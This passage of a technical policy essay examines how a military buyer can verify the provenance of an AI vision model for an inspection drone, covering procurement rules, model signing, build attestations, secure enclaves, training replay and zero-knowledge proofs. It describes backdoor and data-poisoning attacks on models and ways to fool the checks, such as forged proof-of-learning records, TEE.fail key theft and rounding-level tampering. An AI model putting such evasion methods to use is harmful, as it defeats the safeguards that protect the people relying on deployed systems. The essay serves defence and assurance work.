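The Department of War's instruction supports part of this approach. For each "AI-enabled capability", a term that clearly covers the drone's vision model, Pentagon organisations must assess the risks of its intended use and set measurable performance benchmarks. They must verify that the system meets these benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring its performance against them during operation. These duties apply even if the narrower duty to record models and datasets does not.

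Contractors and government testers do developmental testing together to find design faults. Operational testers then evaluate the software in realistic missions. They can use the contractor's evidence, but the instruction also calls for periodic, independent government cybersecurity tests, because automated results supply only part of what an official needs.

Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a Pentagon checklist on responsible AI, comes closer to linking results to files. It prompts teams to plan a "traceability matrix" that tracks model versions alongside the results of verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does the job its users need). It also prompts them to document who collected and labelled the data and how it was modified. However, a team could identify models in the matrix by version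 name alone, and two different files can share a name. Adding each file's digest would fix this with almost no extra work.

The UK Ministry of Defence brings more of its requirements together in one document, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. This directive to the ministry's own teams covers AI from planning through development to use, including verification and validation, and links this work to the ministry's ethical principles for AI. Responsible AI Senior Officers oversee how their parts of the ministry apply it. In the American system, a programme has to combine separate rules on software, testing, cybersecurity and responsible AI.

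The British arrangement makes it less likely that a backdoor will be missed because the security team and the testers each leave it to the other, but it does not by itself improve the evidence. Both governments direct their rules mainly at their own organisations, so a contractor's duties still depend on its contract. Neither government has a general pass mark for finding cracks in aircraft, so the buyer has to specify in the contract the score it wants, the photographs it will accept as a test, and the changes that require a new test.

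### Whether to believe the record

The contractor writes most of the record about its own work, so an engineer could leave out a second dataset or describe a training run that never happened. A signature would show who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not, according to CISA, that it is accurate or complete. A knowingly false record could expose the contractor to a False Claims Act case, which discourages lying but does not prevent honest mistakes.

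The government can check some entries itself by recomputing the digests, rerunning the test on C-01 and, as CISA suggests, using analysis tools to look for packages missing from the list. It cannot as easily check whether D-01 was the only dataset in the training run, or whether the mechanics really reviewed the labels. Officials should give more weight to entries that someone outside the company has reproduced.

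Records made in good faith can also be incomplete. In the AI software stack that Cesarano and Monperrus examined, a list of only the dependencies that the projects declared would have missed about 59% of the total, though this figure does not measure how incomplete contractors' lists actually are. If a newly found flaw were in a package missing from the list, a search would find nothing, and the officer would wrongly conclude that the drones were safe. Bynum and CISA both ask for lists to include indirect dependencies for this reason.

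Suppliers of base models may disclose little about their training data. Bynum's list must include the datasets used to train each model, and the amendment contains no explicit exception for a contractor that cannot find out. Read strictly, it would stop the drone contractor from using most models whose developers keep their data secret, even ones that had passed every test. Supporters could reply that this is intended, because only a threat to sales will make developers disclose more. That threat might work on a company that wants Pentagon business, but it would have little effect on a foreign developer that gives its model away. The requirement would also tempt contractors to guess which datasets were used.

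CISA has a more workable rule. Whoever writes the record must mark missing information as either unknown or deliberately withheld, and customers may treat the record as incomplete if the writer withholds essential details. Buyers can expect unknowns in the record of a free public model, but if a paid supplier withholds information, they have reason to negotiate or choose another supplier. The Air Force could accept a model with an unknown history for the inspection drone if the contractor tested it more heavily, but it might refuse the same gap in a model that selects targets.

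The last objection is that a complete list would help an attacker who stole it. The attacker could look up published flaws in the exact version of each package, and could download the base model to practise attacks in private. Besides components, Bynum's list would also reveal accounts, permissions, network paths and safety filter settings. The amendment calls for guidance on storing the lists, with strict access controls and central repositories. Central storage makes it easier to search all contracts for a flawed model, but a single break-in could expose many contractors.

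The Department of War already treats SBOMs and test data for software with a specific military use as controlled technical information, a kind of CUI, and requires its organisations to protect them accordingly. The G7 agencies point out that a list does little for security unless organisations connect it to tools that scan for vulnerabilities. An unread list in a central repository would not help the officer, but an attacker could still steal it.

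The benefit of sharing the list of components probably outweighs the risk. An attacker can often try a known flaw without first confirming that the package is there, but the officer cannot fix 400 drones without knowing what they run. Sharing permissions and filter settings is harder to justify, because they would help an intruder considerably and are rarely needed to find out whether a new flaw affects the fleet. The contractor could send the Pentagon the list of components, digests and test results, and keep the permissions and filter settings on its own protected systems, where an assessor could inspect them.

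## What signatures, secure hardware and proofs of training can establish

The inspection drone's record lists one dataset, one base model and one training run, but a dishonest engineer could have written all of it afterwards. To make the record harder to fake, the contractor can sign its files, have its computers sign a statement about each step, train on chips that report what software they ran, or prove that the listed data produced the listed weights. Each method gives stronger evidence than the one before it, but also costs more. Signing is almost free, while mathematical proofs have so far covered only very small models or single steps in training larger ones.

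### Hashes and signatures

Each digest in the drone's record is a short code that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest. An attacker would have to try about 2^256 files, or roughly 10^77, to find a corrupted model that matches the digest of a given genuine model.

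A digital signature connects a digest to whoever holds a private key. Only the holder can make the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, the configuration and the settings for preparing images. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine weights from one release with a genuine configuration from another, and every signature would still be valid. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a format that prevents this by covering all the files with one signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software computes each file's digest, lists the digests and signs the list. If an attacker changes a file, its digest no longer matches the one in the list, and editing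 the list to match makes the signature invalid.

The signer can use a company key or Sigstore, a signing service from the open-source community. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that Sigstore ties a short-lived key to an identity the signer already has, and records the signature in a public log. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, and developers who watch the log can notice signatures that someone else made in their name.

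Signing takes little computing time, because the software only has to read each file once. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025), by Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, recommends checking the signature when a model reaches a public repository, when a team chooses it for deployment, and when it becomes the starting point for another model. The drone contractor's engineers should therefore check the base model on the day they download it and again just before fine-tuning. If the developer never signed the model, the contractor can sign its own copy, but this proves only that the file has not changed since the contractor signed it.

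A signature check is reliable only if the private key is safe and the user knows whose signature to expect. The example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the user to name the expected signer. This matters because the criminals who uploaded the fake OpenAI model to Hugging Face could have given it a valid signature of their own.

Even the right signature shows only who released the model and that nobody has altered it since. A developer can unknowingly sign a model containing the stencil backdoor. Maruseac and colleagues also point out that public repositories don't show whether an uploaded model is the one that training produced. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, wants to extend signatures to tamper-proof records of how a model was made (*Signing ML Artifacts*, 2025).

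### Signed statements about each step

Software developers can already sign the history of a program as well as the finished file. The in-toto framework gives each step its own signed statement. *Atlas* (2025) explains how a project's owner can use these statements to check that only the expected parties carried out each step, and that the steps happened in the expected order. SLSA, a related standard, sets out what a statement about building a program should contain. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists these contents as the output, the system that built it, the instructions and settings, and the other files used in the build.

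An attestation is a signed statement of this kind, and the inspection drone needs three. The sketch below uses the shortened digests from the drone's record and invented digests for the training code and software environment.

```
photographs    a94b --+
base model     7c1e --+
training code  51d2 --+--> [training] --> weights 2f60
environment    c07a --+                        |

[conversion]

|

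v
           test report 90d3 <-- [test] <-- drone file e518
```

Each word in square brackets marks a step that produces an attestation. The training attestation, for example, lists the four inputs and the resulting weights. An Air Force officer can still trace e518 back to its sources, but each link is now signed.

If the engineer who ran the training signs the statement, the contractor still has only the engineer's word that it is true. The contractor should instead set up a training service that engineers can send jobs to but cannot modify. The service fetches the inputs, computes their digests, runs the training and signs the result with a key that no engineer can read.

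The Air Force and the contractor also have to agree in advance on the digests they expect. Otherwise the attestations would record a changed dataset and nobody would reject it. The table assumes they have agreed on digests for the photographs, base model, code and environment.

| Alteration | Does the check fail? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the base model after the download | Yes | The training attestation no longer names 7c1e |
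| An engineer adds 200 photographs to the dataset | Yes | The dataset's digest is no longer a94b |
| A package in the environment updates itself | Yes | The environment's digest is no longer c07a |
| An intruder edits the weights before conversion | Yes | The file going into conversion is not 2f60 |
| The contractor skips the test | Yes | No signed report names e518 |
| Labellers mark corroded panels as sound before anyone computes the first digest | No | a94b has included the false labels from the start |
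| The base model's developer publishes a backdoored model | No | 7c1e is the developer's genuine file |
| An intruder takes over the training service | No | The service signs whatever the intruder wants |

Attestations work well against the first five alterations, which happen between recorded steps. They do not help if the inputs were already bad or if the attacker controls the computer that signs. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* warns against treating a build attestation as proof that a system is safe.

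Checking the build history might have stopped the malicious LiteLLM packages, which attackers uploaded with a stolen token. A contractor that accepted only packages with an attestation from LiteLLM's own build service would have rejected anything the attackers uploaded directly. The check would not have helped if the attackers had also controlled that service.

Producing attestations mainly requires engineering time to set up the training service. They are used for ordinary software, and the code-hosting company GitHub offers them to its customers. Their use for models is newer. *Sentry* (2025) describes Google's Model Transparency initiative, which proposes applying Sigstore and SLSA to machine learning.

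### Chips that report what they ran

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is meant to protect a program even from an intruder who controls the rest of the computer. The processor encrypts the program's memory and isolates it from the operating system, so a cloud company's administrators cannot read or change it. The processor can also sign a report about what it is running.

To fine-tune the drone's model in an enclave on a rented machine, the contractor and the chip go through an exchange much like the one between a returning drone and the update server:

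1. The contractor sends the machine a fresh random number.
2. The chip computes a digest of the software it has loaded into the enclave.
3. The chip signs the digest and the random number with an attestation key that its maker has certified.
4. The contractor checks the signature and compares the digest with that of the approved training software.
5. If they match, the contractor sends the enclave the key that decrypts the aircraft photographs.

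When training ends, the software in the enclave should put the digests of the photographs, the base model and the new weights into a second signed report. Without these digests, the Air Force would know that the approved software had run but not what data it had used.

The slowdown from training inside an enclave depends heavily on the kind of chip. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the image model ViT-Large on 2,048 samples took 6.8 seconds normally and 210.7 seconds entirely inside an enclave, 31 times as long. Much of the difference probably comes from using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. The enclave also had too little memory for larger language models.

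Enclaves on graphics processors avoid most of this penalty because the training stays on the fast chip. Contractors can already rent them. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk dates Nvidia's first such product, the H100, to 2023. By 2024, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were promoting enclaves for AI work.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on enclaves from all three leading chipmakers. The attacker plugs a small device between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard, then records the traffic between them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs under $1,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must also take control of the operating system's kernel, and that the attack takes about three minutes.

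The attack works because Intel and AMD processors always encrypt the same data in the same memory location to the same result, so an attacker who sees a result repeat knows that the data has repeated. From such patterns the researchers recovered secret keys, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that Intel's checks still rated as trustworthy. Nvidia's enclaves were also affected, because their attestation depends on the main processor's enclave. With a stolen key, the researchers ran AI programs on an unprotected graphics processor and still passed Nvidia's check.

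TEE.fail works on DDR5, the memory used in the newest servers, whereas two slightly earlier attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on the older DDR4. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD issued advisories in response, and SC Media reported that neither planned a fix. Both companies regard attacks by someone with physical access to the machine as outside the protection they promise.

Whether the Air Force should trust an enclave's report therefore depends on who has physical access to the machine. If the contractor rents it from a large cloud company, the contractor cannot plug anything into it. The cloud company's employees could, but they have little reason to forge a drone contractor's training record unless an adversary has recruited one of them. The report is worth much less if the machine is in the contractor's own server room, because the company that the Air Force is trying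 to check then has all the access it needs to forge the report.

Some attacks need no physical access. Unmitigated Risk also lists a flaw, which Google found in February 2025, that let an attacker load a malicious version of an AMD chip's low-level code because the chip did not verify the code properly. The person checking a report should therefore reject any chip that lacks the latest security updates.

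### Replaying the training

The Air Force could avoid relying on the contractor's machine by repeating the training on its own hardware. This is practical for the inspection drone because the Air Force already has the photographs, the base model is public, and fine-tuning a small vision model does not take long. If the contractor supplies its code and settings, the Air Force can rerun the training and compare the weights.

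Repeating the whole training run would cost too much for a larger model, so researchers have looked for ways to check a sample of it. In proof of learning, proposed in 2021, the trainer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and records the data used between copies. The verifier picks a few intervals, trains the copy saved at the start of each one on the recorded data, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy.

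The results rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. A graphics processor splits each sum among thousands of small units that may finish in a different order each time, and training repeats such sums billions of times. The verifier therefore has to accept any result within a certain distance of the saved copy.

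Forgers can exploit this tolerance. Suppose someone has stolen a finished model and wants to claim to have trained it. The verifier accepts a replay that ends within 0.01 of the next saved copy, and the stolen weights are a distance of 10 from a random starting point. Without doing any training, the forger invents 2,000 saved copies in a straight line from the starting point to the stolen weights, each 0.005 from the next, and claims to have used a learning rate so small that training barely changes the model. Every replay then ends almost where it began, about 0.005 from the next copy, and passes.

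A verifier can block this trick by rejecting implausibly small learning rates, but other tricks exist. *OVIG* (2026), which presents a newer method of checking training, cites *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think* (2023). Nicolas Papernot, who had helped to invent proof of learning, co-wrote the 2023 paper.

A better solution is to remove the tolerance. Engineers can force a graphics processor to add numbers in a fixed order, so that the same training on the same type of chip always gives identical weights. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that training this way takes 1.6–8.2% longer for a language model with seven billion weights on eight chips. Some ways of splitting a very large model across chips are much harder to make repeatable, but the drone contractor is unlikely to need them. It could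 therefore agree to use a fixed order, and the Air Force could just compare digests.

Jin and colleagues combine replay with an enclave for cases where the client is not allowed to see the weights. Training runs on ordinary hardware outside the enclave. The provider divides it into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps, and sends the client a digest of the data at every block boundary. After training, the client chooses which blocks to check, and the enclave recomputes them. Recording slowed training by 11–36% for language models with 8 and 14 billion weights, and by 25–83% for two image models. The slowdown was greater for the image models because hashing takes up a larger share of the time when the model is small.

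The chance of catching a dishonest provider follows the same formula as the mechanics' re-inspection of panels, with blocks in place of panels, so an attacker who wants to poison the drone's model would tamper with as few blocks as possible. With 16 photographs in each training step and four steps in each block, 200 poisoned photographs would fit into four blocks. Checking a tenth of the blocks that contain input data would catch the attacker only about 34% of the time. Blocks with input data are a small part of the total, so the Air Force should check all of them.

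Tolerance for rounding differences is less of a problem here than in the earlier method, at least for training, because planting a backdoor took weight changes orders of magnitude larger than those differences. But when Jin and colleagues applied the same system to a model's answers, using the 16-bit numbers common among AI companies, an attacker could often change the answer by altering the calculation no more than rounding would. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the rounding differences by a factor of at least 1,000 and prevented this attack.

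In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested sampling on a full training run instead of fine-tuning. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every step, links the records so that nobody can remove one, and replays about 1% of the steps at random. Training a model with 2.02 billion weights took at most 19% longer, and the checks caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or swap enough data to poison a model.

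The recording software is vulnerable because it runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate it. That may be reasonable for the public leaderboard they have in mind, where researchers certify their results, but it is risky when the trainer is a contractor with millions of dollars at stake, or when a foreign intelligence service is inside the contractor's network.

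Nobody appears to be using sampled replay in defence procurement yet, but the Air Force could repeat a small fine-tuning job with existing technology.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets the contractor prove, without revealing the data or the weights, that it carried out a calculation correctly. The Air Force would have to trust only the underlying mathematics, and would not need the photographs or an enclave.

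Such proofs rely on checking a huge calculation at random points. Suppose the contractor claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. Repeating the multiplication would be slow. The verifier can instead choose a random list of numbers, r, and compare

C × r with A × (B × r).

This check takes far less work. If C is wrong, the chance that the two sides still match is about one in 2^254 in the number system that *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses for its proofs. A full proof applies more elaborate versions of the check to every operation in a training step and hides the numbers involved.

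Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. The figures below come from Liao and colleagues, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and the survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are not directly comparable.

| What the proof covers | System | Weights in the model | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
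| One update to every weight of an image model | Kaizen | 10.1 million | About 15 minutes |
| One fine-tuning step on one example | zkLoRA | 13 billion | About 4 minutes, plus up to 9 minutes of preparation |
| A finished model's score on a test | zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | About 2 minutes for the operations measured |
| A finished model's answers | Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second |

The largest model in any proof of training has 13 billion weights, but zkLoRA, the method used, covers only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Each proof covers a single training step. If the drone contractor fine-tuned a model of this size on 10,000 repair reports, one at a time, the proofs would take about 29 days on one graphics processor, not counting the preparation. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving the fine-tuning takes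 roughly a thousand times as long as doing it, so the fine-tuning itself would take about 40 minutes.

Proofs of training that cover every weight have so far been limited to models with about ten million weights. Their speed varies widely, and Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes less than a second to prove an update at that size. Such a system might be able to handle a small enough damage detector.

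zkLLMPoT proves a model's score on a test, not how the model was trained, although its name refers to proof of training. The trainer first publishes a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. An auditor then chooses the test, and the trainer proves the score. This order prevents the trainer from adjusting the model to suit the test. The system would be useful if a vendor refused to hand over its weights. For the drone, the Air Force can run the test itself. A hidden backdoor would go unnoticed either way.

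Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that existing proofs cover a whole-number version of the calculation, not the rounded decimals that graphics processors use. The contractor would have to deploy the weights from the proved version, or the proof would apply to a slightly different model. The proofs also protect the data better than the method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the training procedure, often a trade secret, is essentially written into the public part of the proof.

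According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a contractor could not produce a valid proof of training if it swapped in an unapproved training example, skipped an update or changed a setting. The proof would still be valid if the approved examples were poisoned.

These systems are still research prototypes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have published a design for proving the real calculation on the largest models while slowing training by about 2–10%. In June 2026 they estimated that a proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they listed 13 unsolved problems. That estimate looks optimistic, though in about two years researchers have gone from image models with ten million weights to single steps of models with 13 billion.

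### What a contractor can show for its own model

How much the contractor can show depends mostly on how much of the work it did.

If the contractor trained the model from scratch, it can account for every step. It can agree on the dataset's digest with the Air Force before training, train on a service that signs attestations, and make the run repeatable so that the Air Force can replay all or part of it. An enclave on a rented machine would add protection against an intruder in the training service. The Air Force would still have to trust whoever collected and labelled the photographs before the first digest was taken. Cryptography cannot verify that work, so inspectors would need to check it.

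For a fine-tuned model, including the drone's, the contractor can provide the same evidence about its own work. It can prove that base model 7c1e and photographs a94b produced weights 2f60, but it cannot prove what produced 7c1e. At best it has the developer's signature and a description of the training. Only the developer could publish attestations or a replayable record of that training. The contractor could choose a base model whose developer publishes such evidence, even if that model is slightly less accurate.

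The contractor can show very little about a model that it reaches over the internet. It has no file to hash, so it cannot tell whether the vendor has changed the weights. It can ask the same reference questions every day and compare the answers, but this would reveal only clumsy changes. Any better evidence has to come from the vendor. The vendor could run the model in an enclave that reports the digest of the weights, or prove that a particular set of weights produced each answer, as Attestable has done for a model with 31 billion weights. Either would show that the same model was answering each day. Xia and colleagues caution that a vendor could still choose weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one, and every proof would still be valid.

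When a vendor offers neither, the contractor can rely only on a promise in the contract. If the Air Force needs to know exactly which model is assessing its aircraft, it should require one whose weights the contractor can hold.
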